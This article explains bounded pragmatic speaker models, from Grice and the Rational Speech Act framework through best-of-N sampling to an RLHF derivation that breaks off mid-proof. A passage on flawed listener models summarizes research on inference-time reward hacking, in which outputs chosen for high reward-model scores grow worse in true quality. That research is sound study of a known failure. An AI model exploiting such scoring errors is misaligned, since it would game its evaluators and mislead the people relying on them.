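# Bounded pragmatic speaker models of communication in humans and language models

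## Communication as Bayesian reasoning between speaker and listener

A bounded pragmatic speaker is a mathematical model of how a person or machine with limited computing power decides what to say. In *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023) proposed it as a single description of both human speakers and language models. "Pragmatic" refers to pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. The philosophers Paul Grice and David Lewis laid the foundations in the 1960s. Cognitive scientists later turned their ideas into a quantitative model, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which the bounded pragmatic speaker generalizes.

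### Cooperation and convention

People leave a great deal unsaid and are understood anyway. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of a motorist with a stalled car who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by does not say that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the motorist will reasonably assume both.

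Grice explained this by proposing that people in a conversation follow a cooperative principle. They contribute what the conversation's shared purpose requires at that point, and they expect each other to do the same. He listed four groups of maxims under this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). The motorist has no reason to think the passer-by has stopped cooperating, and mentioning the garage would be pointless unless the passer-by thought it might be open. The passer-by knows that the motorist can work this out, so the motorist can conclude that the passer-by means him to think it might be open. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature.

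Some implicatures depend on a speaker openly breaking a maxim. For example, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only the pupil's English and attendance. The teacher knows the pupil well and knows that the reader wants more than this. Because the teacher could have praised the pupil's philosophy but did not, the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at it.

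Grice wanted to show that talk is a form of rational action, and that anyone who cares about informing or influencing others has reason to follow the cooperative principle, but he admitted he was not sure this could be proved. Scientists had a more practical problem, because the maxims make no quantitative predictions. Goodman and Frank (2016) point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that informal theories like Grice's predict only the direction of an effect, while people's judgements in experiments come in degrees. According to the survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), programmers who tried to implement the maxims directly found them vague and overlapping.

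Lewis approached communication through game theory in his 1969 book *Convention*, starting from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). *Convention for One* (2026) describes the smallest game of this kind. A sender sees which of two states the world is in. A receiver sees only the sender's signal, a or b, and must choose between two acts. Both players score 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. The sender has four possible rules for turning states into signals, and the receiver has four for turning signals into acts. Only two of the sixteen pairs of rules succeed every time, and they differ in which signal stands for which state. Either pair works if both players follow it. Lewis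 called such an arbitrary but shared solution to a coordination problem a convention.

Whether human language rests on conventions is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson both argue that convention sheds no light on language. The game is still useful because it defines success, which Grice's maxims do not. Communication succeeds when the listener recovers what the speaker had in mind.

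Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, writes this definition as a formula. Let z* be the speaker's intention, u an utterance, c the context, and L_real(z | u, c) the probability that the real listener, on hearing u in context c, takes the intention to be z. The best utterance maximizes L_real(z* | u, c). The intention may be an object to point out, a route to follow, or a task such as writing a short, faithful summary. In that task, the summary succeeds if a reader would judge that its writer set out to produce a short, faithful summary. The definition assumes that both sides want the listener to infer the intention correctly, so it doesn't cover bluffing in poker.

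### Probabilities over words and over intentions

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment given the text so far, and the probability of a passage is the product of these probabilities. A program can generate text by drawing words from the distribution one at a time or by searching for a passage with a high probability. If the prompt supplies an intention z and a context c, the model becomes a distribution over utterances u for that intention, which Nguyen writes as S(u | z, c), so a language model is already a kind of speaker in this notation.

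The listener has the opposite problem, since the listener has the utterance and wants the intention. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

P(z | u) ∝ P(u | z) × P(z)

In words, the probability of an intention, given what was said, is proportional to how likely someone with that intention would be to say it, times how likely the intention was beforehand. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

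To use Bayes' rule, a listener needs P(u | z), a model of the speaker. The speaker in turn needs a model of the listener. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the general capacity to attribute beliefs and goals to others in order to predict what they will do. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (2021) describes the form relevant here, the ability to build a model of one's conversational partners. This could lead to an infinite regress, in which each party models the other's model of them.

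### The Rational Speech Act model

In the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, speakers and listeners reason about each other, which could lead to an infinite regress. RSA avoids this by starting from a listener who does not reason about the speaker. Goodman and Frank then add a speaker who reasons about that listener, and a second listener who reasons about that speaker.

The *literal listener*, L₀, takes the utterance to be true and otherwise keeps to prior expectations:

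L₀(z | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(z) × P(z)

Here ⟦u⟧(z) equals 1 if the utterance is literally true of z and 0 if it is false. This function represents Lewis's conventions, which settle the dictionary meanings of words before any reasoning begins.

The *pragmatic speaker*, S₁, chooses words by their effect on the literal listener. In the compact form that Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy use in *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*:

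S₁(u | z) ∝ exp( α × [ log L₀(z | u) − C(u) ] )

The term C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which might reflect its length or the rarity of its words. The logarithm measures how well the utterance gets the meaning across. Its negative is called surprisal, so *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) describes the speaker as trying to minimize the literal listener's surprisal at the intended meaning. When the rationality parameter α is close to zero, the speaker picks almost at random among the true utterances, and when it is very large, the speaker nearly always picks the best one. With α equal to 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to L₀(z | u).

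The *pragmatic listener*, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L₁(z | u) ∝ S₁(u | z) × P(z)

Together, the three formulas favor utterances that follow Grice's maxims. A false utterance has probability zero, an uninformative one has low utility, and a long-winded one is penalized for its length.

### A reference game with three objects

Such models are usually tested on reference games, in which a speaker and listener see the same few objects and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. Suppose the objects are a red desk, a yellow desk and a red chair, each equally likely to be the target, and the speaker must say one of the words "red", "yellow", "desk" or "chair". Every word has zero cost, and α is 1.

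When the literal listener hears "red", it assigns probability 0.5 each to the red desk and the red chair. "Desk" likewise gives each of the two desks 0.5, while "yellow" and "chair" each give a single object probability 1. The speaker's probabilities come from rescaling these values so that they sum to 1 for each object. For the red chair, the listener's probabilities of 0.5 for "red" and 1 for "chair" become 1/3 and 2/3.

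| The speaker means | "red" | "yellow" | "desk" | "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the red desk | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| the yellow desk | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the red chair | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "red" uses the first column. Its entries are 1/2 for the red desk and 1/3 for the red chair, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Although "red" is equally true of both, the listener favours the desk because a speaker who meant the chair had a better word available and would probably have used it. This is the same inference as in the recommendation letter example. Goodman and Frank's example has three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. Told that "my friend has glasses", people tend to choose the face with only glasses, and the model's predictions have closely matched average human judgements in small games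 like this.

How strongly the listener favors the desk depends on the settings. Raising α to 4 increases the desk's probability from 0.6 to 0.89, since a more rational speaker would rarely use "red" for the chair. Utterance costs can remove the preference altogether. If "chair" is an awkward word with a cost of log 2 (about 0.69), a speaker who means the chair will say "red" half the time, and the listener will consider the desk and the chair equally likely.

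The recursion can continue with a second speaker who reasons about the pragmatic listener and a second listener who reasons about that speaker. In this game, the extra round raises the probability of the desk only from 0.60 to 0.64. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that more rounds do not always help communication. Each round never lowers the sum of the expected utility, weighted by α, and the spread of the speaker's word choices, which they read as a measure of low effort. But the expected utility itself can fall, depending on α and the starting listener.

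The listener may also be unsure what the speaker cares about. Goodman and Frank describe an extension in which the listener infers the speaker's topic along with the facts. If someone says that a kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener infers that the speaker probably wants to convey annoyance at the price, because a kettle is very unlikely to cost that much. The same calculation explains how listeners interpret both hyperbole and "red".

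Goodman and Frank offer RSA as a description of a language user's competence. They leave open which mental process produces that competence, so accepting RSA does not require believing that people carry out these calculations. They also distinguish the listener's assumption that speakers are rational from the question of whether speakers actually are. It may likewise be possible to describe a machine in this form, and the machine may even behave as the description predicts, without working that way internally.

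### The missing list of alternatives

Every number in the desk game depends on the speaker having four words to choose from. Adding options can change which object the listener favours, even when the objects, the word heard and the reasoning stay the same. Suppose the speaker may also say "red desk". A speaker who means the red desk now has a phrase that identifies it uniquely and uses that phrase half the time. The probability of saying just "red" therefore falls to 1/4 for the desk, while it stays at 1/3 for the chair, so a listener who hears "red" favours the chair by 0.57 to 0.43. If the speaker may say "red chair" as well, the listener favours the desk again, with probability 0.56.

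RSA assumes that speakers choose from a known and fixed set of candidate utterances, which Fried and colleagues name as a key limitation. The experimenter fixes this set in a laboratory, but nobody does so outside the laboratory. Goodman and Frank leave open how people arrive at the alternatives they consider, and they warn that the computation can become prohibitive when the number of utterances is large.

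The number of possible utterances grows very fast with their length. A vocabulary of only a thousand words gives 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to check one by one, and utterances have no maximum length. Zhao and colleagues study speakers who guide a person through a building, with instructions such as to walk past the stairs, go out by the door and wait on the porch. There is no finite list of ways to say that. An RSA speaker would have to score every possible wording to be sure of choosing the best, and an RSA listener would have to do the same to turn scores into probabilities.

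People do not consider every possible utterance before they speak. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues and Nguyen both draw on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, from the 1950s, which describes agents who act sensibly within the limits of their time, knowledge and computing power instead of finding the best possible action. Engineers had earlier faced the same problem of having too many utterances to compare. The first programs for pragmatic reasoning relied on hand-written grammars, which kept the set of possible descriptions small. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, replaced the grammar with a neural network trained to describe pictures, and applied pragmatic reasoning only to a sample of its descriptions. The bounded pragmatic speaker has the same two parts, one that proposes a few candidates and one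 that predicts how a listener would interpret them.

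## How a bounded pragmatic speaker chooses what to say

A speaker without limits sets the standard for one with limits. Nguyen's *unbounded pragmatic speaker* has unlimited computing power and a perfect copy of the real listener. It says each utterance with a probability proportional to the chance that the real listener will infer the right intention from it:

S_unbounded(u | z*, c) ∝ L_real(z* | u, c)

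An unbounded pragmatic speaker can try every possible utterance on its copy of the listener and say whichever scores highest. People and language models lack both the time to do this and a copy of the listener.

### The product form

Nguyen defines the bounded pragmatic speaker by multiplying two probabilities:

S(u | z*, c) ∝ S_base(u | z*, c) × L_ToM(z* | u, c)

The first factor, the base speaker, gives the probability that u would occur to the speaker for this intention, before the speaker considers the listener. Zhao and colleagues describe it as general knowledge of language and the world, including habits such as a style of speech or a social bias. The second factor, the listener model (ToM stands for "theory of mind"), gives the speaker's estimate of the probability that the listener will take u to mean z*. *CRAFT* (2026), which extends the model to several speakers at once, uses the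 same definition.

The context c is everything the task supplies apart from the intention. In the summary task it is the article, and in a reference game it is the set of objects on view. The two factors can use different amounts of this context. In *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, the base speaker receives only the picture it has to describe, while the listener model also receives a second picture that the listener might confuse with the first. Any preference for descriptions that distinguish the two pictures therefore comes from the listener model.

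The formula is Bayes' rule with the roles changed, since the speaker knows the intention and must choose an utterance. The base speaker supplies the prior, and the listener model supplies the likelihood. The result is the probability that the speaker said u, given that the listener understood. The speaker can choose utterances with exactly these probabilities by drawing an utterance from the base speaker and then an interpretation of it from the listener model. If the interpretation is z*, the speaker says the utterance. Otherwise, it discards the utterance and starts again.

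The speaker in the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is a special case of the bounded pragmatic speaker. When α is 1, the probability that the RSA speaker chooses utterance u is proportional to L₀(z | u) × exp(−C(u)). This matches the product form if the listener model is the literal listener and the cost of an utterance is the negative logarithm of its base probability, so that utterances that rarely occur to the speaker have a high cost. Unlike RSA's cost function, a base speaker can also generate utterances, so nobody has to list the alternatives in advance.

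### The sampling form

The product form still has RSA's problem of too many utterances to score, so Zhao and colleagues borrow a hypothesis from cognitive science, that people approximate such calculations by drawing a few samples. Their bounded pragmatic speaker works in two steps:

1. Draw N candidates u₁, …, u_N from S_base(u | z*, c).
2. Say the candidate with the highest L_ToM(z* | u, c).

Engineers call this procedure best-of-N sampling when they apply it to a language model and a scoring function. The base speaker generates the candidate utterances, but how likely it was to generate each one doesn't affect the choice among them.

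### An example with three utterances

Suppose a speaker has only three ways to express an intention. Utterance A is a vague stock phrase that comes to mind easily. Utterance C is an unusual wording that nearly every listener would understand. Utterance B lies in between. The base probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The listener model gives them scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

The product form multiplies each pair, which gives 0.18, 0.21 and 0.09. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.48, gives 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.1875, so B ranks highest.

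In the sampling form, the speaker says C whenever at least one of the N draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ. It says A only if every draw is A, which has probability 0.6ᴺ. Otherwise, it says B. The last column of the table shows how often the listener would infer the right intention if the listener model's scores are correct.

| Speaker | A | B | C | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base speaker alone (N = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
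| Sampling form, N = 3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Sampling form, N = 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Product form | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.59 |
| Unbounded speaker | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The sampling form and the product form are different models. With one draw, the sampling form is the base speaker. As the number of draws, N, grows, it moves towards the unbounded speaker's best choice, C, and eventually says C almost every time. The product form has no N, so it still weighs the prior however much computing power is available. Zhao and colleagues have their product speaker say its most probable utterance instead of drawing one at random. That speaker would say B every time and succeed 70% of the time, while an unbounded speaker following the same policy would say C and succeed 90% of the time.

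They also use the listener model differently. The sampling form uses only the ranking of the scores, whereas the product form also depends on their size. If the scores were 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, best-of-10 would still choose C with probability 0.65, because the order is unchanged. The product form would give probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, almost the same as the base speaker's, because the listener would understand all three options about equally well. If a speaker's word choices shift when the gap between two scores widens but their order stays the same, that counts against the sampling form.

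### When one form approximates the other

Nguyen treats the sampling form as an approximation to the product form, so the candidate that the listener scores highest among a few samples should be roughly the best of all utterances by the product. In the example, the most likely output is B for N between 2 and 6, which agrees with the product form. From N = 7 onwards it is C, and further sampling widens the disagreement, even though more computation should improve an approximation.

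The approximation is sound if the same utterance scores highest under both rules and N is large enough for the samples to include it. That happens when the base speaker spreads its probability fairly evenly over a small set of sensible utterances and gives the rest almost nothing. The prior then filters out the rest, and only the listener's score matters among the utterances that remain. Nguyen describes a good base speaker as one that concentrates on few utterances, but that doesn't ensure its probability is spread evenly among them. In the example it isn't, since A is six times as probable as C.

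The two forms can also agree because N happens to suit the scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the match is exact for outputs whose scores vary continuously and never tie. In the notation used here, an utterance's listener score must be proportional to the (N − 1)th power of the share of the base speaker's output that scores no higher. At N = 2, the score must therefore be proportional to the utterance's percentile. The three utterances happen to come close to this. Their percentiles, taken at the midpoint of each one's range, are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, and their scores are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Best-of-2 therefore selects them with probabilities 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19, nearly the same as under the product form.

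For larger N, best-of-N is closest to a product that gives the listener scores more weight. Raising those scores to the seventh power before multiplying gives 0.002, 0.34 and 0.66, which is close to best-of-10. Drawing more candidates thus has much the same effect as raising the rationality parameter α in RSA. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a related general result for long texts in which each word depends on a limited stretch of earlier words and the score is a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring words. If N grows exponentially with length and the weight on the score is chosen appropriately, the difference per word between best-of-N and the weighted product shrinks to zero. However, drawing exponentially many candidates takes a lot of computation, which a bounded speaker by definition has in limited supply.

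The speaker can avoid this problem by changing the second step to choose among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their listener scores, instead of always saying the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this procedure converges to the product form as the number of candidates N grows, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/N. In the example, with ten candidates, B has a probability of 0.43 and C about 0.18, compared with 0.44 and 0.19 under the product form. A speaker who wants the most probable utterance under the product form can instead rank the candidates by the product itself and say the top one. With ten candidates, that speaker says B 97% of the time.

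### Why a speaker might keep weighing the prior

If the listener model is right, the prior can only make the choice worse once the candidates have been generated. It makes the product speaker choose B when C would work better. The reason to keep the prior is that listener models are often wrong.

*Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) argued that a speaker that optimizes a learned listener model may produce sentences that get exactly the right response from the model but look nothing like human language. To guard against this, the system multiplied the base speaker's score, S_base, raised to a power λ, by the listener's score raised to the power 1 − λ. With λ at zero, people picked the right picture most often, but the descriptions were less fluent. A λ of just 0.02 restored fluency to the base speaker's level, 4.8 out of 5, with little loss of accuracy. Higher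 values made the captions more generic. For one pair of pictures, the caption changed from "a hamburger on the ground" to "mike is holding the burger" and then to "the airplane is in the sky" as λ increased.

With λ fixed at 0.02, people chose the right picture 66% of the time when the system drew one candidate, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 draws.

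A later experiment found the prior less useful. In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a speaker to describe photographs to a machine listener, using a vocabulary of 200 words. The speaker ranked its candidates by its own probability times the listener model's score raised to a power w. In training with similar-looking photographs as distractors, accuracy was 83% with w at 0, where the listener model's score has no effect, 85% with w at 1, and 88% with w at 1,000, where the prior has almost no effect. Fluency was about the same at the two higher settings. The prior probably mattered less because the listener model had few errors for the speaker to exploit. It had learned to imitate the same listener that judged the speaker, and predicted that listener's choices 89% of the time. The small vocabulary also left little room for bizarre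 sentences.

The danger of a flawed listener model grows with N. Suppose one percentage point of base probability moves from C to a fourth utterance, D. The listener model scores D at 0.95, above every other utterance, but real listeners understand it only 5% of the time. With one draw, the speaker succeeds 47% of the time. The success rate rises to 75% at N = 11, because the speaker draws C much more often than D. With more draws, D is more likely to be among the candidates, and the speaker chooses it for its high score. At N = 100 the success rate is 36%, worse than with no listener model, and it eventually falls to 5%. The product form, with the same faulty scores, succeeds 57% of the time, because D's low base probability keeps the speaker from choosing it often.

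Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. They study best-of-N with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Nguyen counts such a predictor as a listener model. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed such a reversal on a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, best-of-N first made language models more accurate and then less accurate, even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

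### Search capability and pragmatic capability

Zhao and colleagues give two conditions that the sampling form of a bounded speaker must meet to say the best possible utterance, the one an unbounded speaker would choose. That utterance must be among the candidates, and the listener model must rank it first.

Zhao and colleagues call the ability to meet the first condition *search capability*. It depends on the base speaker, which must give the best utterance enough probability to be likely to appear in a few draws. If that probability is p, then N draws include the utterance with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the speaker needs roughly 1/p draws for a fair chance. Zhao and colleagues gave their models eleven candidates per route: ten random draws and the instruction the model would have given anyway. Eleven random draws would include an utterance of base probability 0.1 about 69% of the time,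 but one of probability 0.01 only about 10% of the time.

*Pragmatic capability* is the listener model's ability to meet the second condition, which only requires it to rank the best candidate first. Its scores can be far off as probabilities, and it can misjudge utterances that never become candidates. The product form is more demanding because the choice also depends on base probabilities. In the three-utterance example, the listener model is perfect and C is available, yet the product speaker ranks B first. It would rank C first only if C's base probability were more than seven-ninths of B's.

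Nguyen lists three causes of failure in place of two conditions:

- Limited search: the base speaker gives the best utterance too little probability.
- A wrong listener model: its predictions differ from what the real listener would make of the utterance.
- Poor inference: both parts are good, but the procedure that combines them is too slow or makes mistakes.

The distinction matters because each cause has its own remedy, and effort spent on the wrong part is largely wasted. Nguyen's examples are training on more text for the base speaker, adding a better scoring function for the listener model, and devising new ways of generating text for inference. Zhao and colleagues devised a way to measure the two capabilities separately and applied it in experiments where people followed machine-written instructions.

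Limited search and poor inference are hard to tell apart. With three draws, the speaker in the example misses C 73% of the time. The cause could be that the base speaker rarely proposes C, or that the procedure stops too soon. Raising C's base probability to 0.3 or raising N to 10 would each lift the chance of finding C to about 65%. Zhao and colleagues recommend a better inference algorithm when a speaker's search capability is weak, so they treat the two as one problem, while Nguyen treats them as separate. A clearer case of poor inference is a program that writes word by word, always choosing the most likely next word, because it can miss the sentence that has the highest overall probability under the base speaker.

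Zhao and colleagues call search and pragmatic capability orthogonal. A speaker can be a flawless judge of instructions and unable to come up with a good one, or the reverse. As definitions, the two are indeed separate, but their effects on success are entangled. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing among a model's outputs by an imperfect score, there are cases in which the result falls short of a good alternative by at least

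¼ × √(coverage × error)

Here "error" is the average squared error of the score on the base model's own outputs. "Coverage", despite its name, increases as the base model becomes less likely to produce the good answers. For a single best answer, it is one divided by that answer's probability. Because the two terms multiply, every flaw in the listener model does more harm when the base speaker is weak. A score can be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare utterances, and a speaker with poor search capability has to look for its best utterance among the rare ones.

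### Formal and functional competence

Both papers on the bounded pragmatic speaker relate its two parts to a distinction from cognitive science. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. It includes knowing, for example, that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in the bedroom" takes "are" even though the singular "bedroom" is next to the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning, none of which is specific to language.

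They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. The regions that respond to sentences show little activity when people do arithmetic or think about what someone else believes. Some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

Nguyen assigns formal competence to the base speaker and functional competence to the listener model. Zhao and colleagues likewise present their framework as a mathematical version of the distinction. Both divisions separate producing well-formed language from making it serve a purpose, but they divide the necessary abilities differently. Zhao and colleagues define the base speaker as including general knowledge of the world, which Mahowald and colleagues class as functional. To propose "wait on the porch", for example, a base speaker needs the information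 that the route ends at a porch, which grammar can't supply. The listener model also needs formal competence, because predicting how someone will take a sentence requires working out how the words fit together. Of the four functional capacities, social reasoning most resembles a listener model, so a speaker could have excellent functional competence in logic and factual knowledge and still have poor pragmatic capability.

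The distinction between formal and functional language abilities is also less clear in language models than in the account of the brain. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested five models on five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they located a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task when the rest is disabled. Formal circuits shared few components with functional circuits, but they also shared few with each other, so there was no single "language network" like the one in the brain studies. A division did appear when they tested each circuit on the other tasks, with both formal and functional circuits doing better on tasks of their own type.

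## Mathematical arguments that language models fit the description

A program that samples captions and scores them with a listener network is a bounded pragmatic speaker by design. An ordinary language model is a single network with no part labelled as a listener, but Nguyen argues that it also fits the description. Nguyen gives three results: one for all language models, one for models whose outputs a second program reranks, and one for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). All three concern how a model's output probabilities can be written mathematically, and none requires looking inside the network.

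### A language model as its own listener

Let S(u | z, c) be any language model. Nguyen uses it as the base speaker and then uses it again as the listener model, by setting L_ToM(z* | u, c) ∝ S(u | z*, c). The product form then multiplies the model by itself:

S_base(u | z*, c) × L_ToM(z* | u, c) ∝ S(u | z*, c)²

Squaring keeps positive numbers in the same order, so the language model and the speaker built from it have the same most probable utterance. Nguyen concludes that the two behave identically in every communication game.

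That holds only for speakers who always choose their most probable utterance. Squaring the probabilities changes the rest of the distribution. If the model gives utterances A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A model that samples its outputs at random would produce C one time in ten, while the supposedly equivalent speaker would produce it about one time in 46.

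The difference is large enough that researchers have tried to exploit it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proposes raising a model's probabilities for whole outputs to a power, as a substitute for further training. Tomihari and Sato (2026) report in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that this let a base model without further training match or beat models trained by reinforcement learning. However, in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained a model to match the resulting distribution directly and found that the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks.

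Finding the most probable utterance is also a problem because language models write one word at a time. Suppose a reply starts with "Well" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "No" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. Each "Well" reply has a probability of 0.06, so the "No" reply, at 0.4, is the most probable. But a program that always picks the most likely next word will write "Well". Squaring the probabilities of whole replies gives the "No" reply 82% of the total, while squaring the probabilities of the first word gives "Well" 69%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gap between the two methods depends on how widely the possible continuations spread, which can't be determined from the next word's probabilities alone.

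Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that the search procedure their models use to write instructions finds more probable instructions than a few random draws would. They put the search output in a pool with N random draws from the same model, and a bounded pragmatic speaker picks the instruction in the pool to which the model assigns the highest probability. If the assumption holds, that is usually the instruction the original model would have given. With N = 10, the search output was more probable than all ten draws in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining 10% to 30%, the bounded pragmatic speaker and the original model might give different instructions. The assumption fails for a model that draws its output at random, because that output is one of eleven random draws and is the most probable only about one time in eleven.

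### What Bayes' rule requires of a listener

It is doubtful whether the second copy of the model deserves the name "listener". A listener hears an utterance and decides how likely each intention is. If the listener expects people to talk the way S does, Bayes' rule gives

L(z | u) = S(u | z) × P(z) / Σ S(u | z′) × P(z′)

where the sum runs over every intention z′ that the speaker might have. The denominator is the overall frequency of u. For a single utterance it is a constant, so one can ignore it when comparing intentions. But a speaker does the opposite, comparing utterances for a single intention, and the denominator differs from one utterance to the next. The self-listener leaves it out.

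Suppose there are two equally likely intentions, z₁ and z₂. People say u₁ with probability 0.6 whichever intention they have. They say u₂ with probability 0.4 when they mean z₁ and 0.1 when they mean z₂. (The remaining 0.3 under z₂ goes to other utterances.) The speaker wants to convey z₁.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability under z₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Base probability under z₂ | 0.6 | 0.1 |
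| Self-listener's score for z₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product with the self-listener | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Bayesian listener's probability of z₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product with the Bayesian listener | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A speaker with the self-listener picks u₁, which leaves the real listener guessing between z₁ and z₂ and right about the intention 50% of the time. A speaker with the Bayesian listener picks u₂, which raises this to 80%. The products are close only because the base speaker still gives u₁ a higher probability. In the sampling form, a speaker with the Bayesian listener would say u₂ whenever it was among the candidates.

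The self-listener loses the central idea of the Rational Speech Act model. In the desk game, a speaker who means the red chair tends to avoid "red" because the word also fits the red desk. The self-listener cannot penalize "red" for this because its score depends on only one intention. Its scores for u₁ are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so they are not probabilities over intentions. They measure how typical an utterance is for an intention, not how well the utterance identifies that intention. The two measures rank utterances in the same order in special cases, such as when all utterances are equally common overall.

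Language models can still communicate well. A model trained on the writing of people who avoid ambiguity may learn to avoid it too, in which case S already gives ambiguous utterances a low probability. The same language model can also be used to build a proper Bayesian listener, by running it on rival intentions and normalizing over them. But this requires a list of rival intentions, and as the table shows, a speaker that uses this listener can choose different utterances from the original model.

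### Choosing among samples with a learned score

Nguyen's second result concerns best-of-N sampling with a separately trained scoring function R(u). Setting L_ToM(z* | u, c) ∝ exp(R(u)) makes the procedure equivalent to the sampling form of the bounded pragmatic speaker. The exponential makes all scores positive without changing their order. Nguyen's examples of scoring functions include rerankers for speech recognition and computer code.

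The description fits these programs easily because they have two separate parts, and an engineer can replace either one. The only doubt is whether the scorer counts as a listener. A listener model should give the probability that the listener infers z*, but R(u) can be any number. If the scores have a maximum, R_max, we can treat exp(R(u) − R_max), which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the listener takes the utterance as intended, and assign the remaining probability to all other reactions. But this works for any scoring function with a maximum, including one that rewards long words, so it does not show that a scorer resembles a listener. Whether it does depends on what the scorer learned to predict.

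### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reranking requires several drafts for every output. RLHF instead changes the language model so that a single draft is likely to be good. Developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a reward model R(u) to give the preferred output the higher score. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, S₀. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers have often already fine-tuned S₀ on example responses, so the base speaker is not necessarily a pure imitation of internet text.

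The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(S ‖ S₀) = Σ S(u) × log[ S(u) / S₀(u) ]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose S₀ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A speaker who always says A then has a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, and one who always says C has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. The divergence is infinite if S ever says something that S₀ never would.

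For a given intention and context, training tries to maximize

J(S) = Σ S(u) × R(u) − β × KL(S ‖ S₀)

The first term is the average reward, and β, a positive number, sets the size of the penalty for moving away from S₀. A few lines of algebra turn this into the product form.

1. Write out the divergence and divide both sides by −β:
 −J(S)/β = Σ S(u) × { log[ S(u) / S₀(u) ] − R(u)/β }
2. R(u)/β is the logarithm of exp(R(u)/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:
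 −J(S)/β = Σ S(u) × log[ S(u) / ( S₀(u) exp(R(u)/β) ) ]
3. The expression S₀(u) exp(R(u)/β) need not add up to 1 over all utterances. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:
 S*(u) = S₀(u) exp(R(u)/β) / Z
4. Replace S₀(u) exp(R(u)/β) in step 2 with Z × S*(u). The probabilities S(u) add up to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum:
 −J(S)/β = KL(S ‖ S*) − log Z
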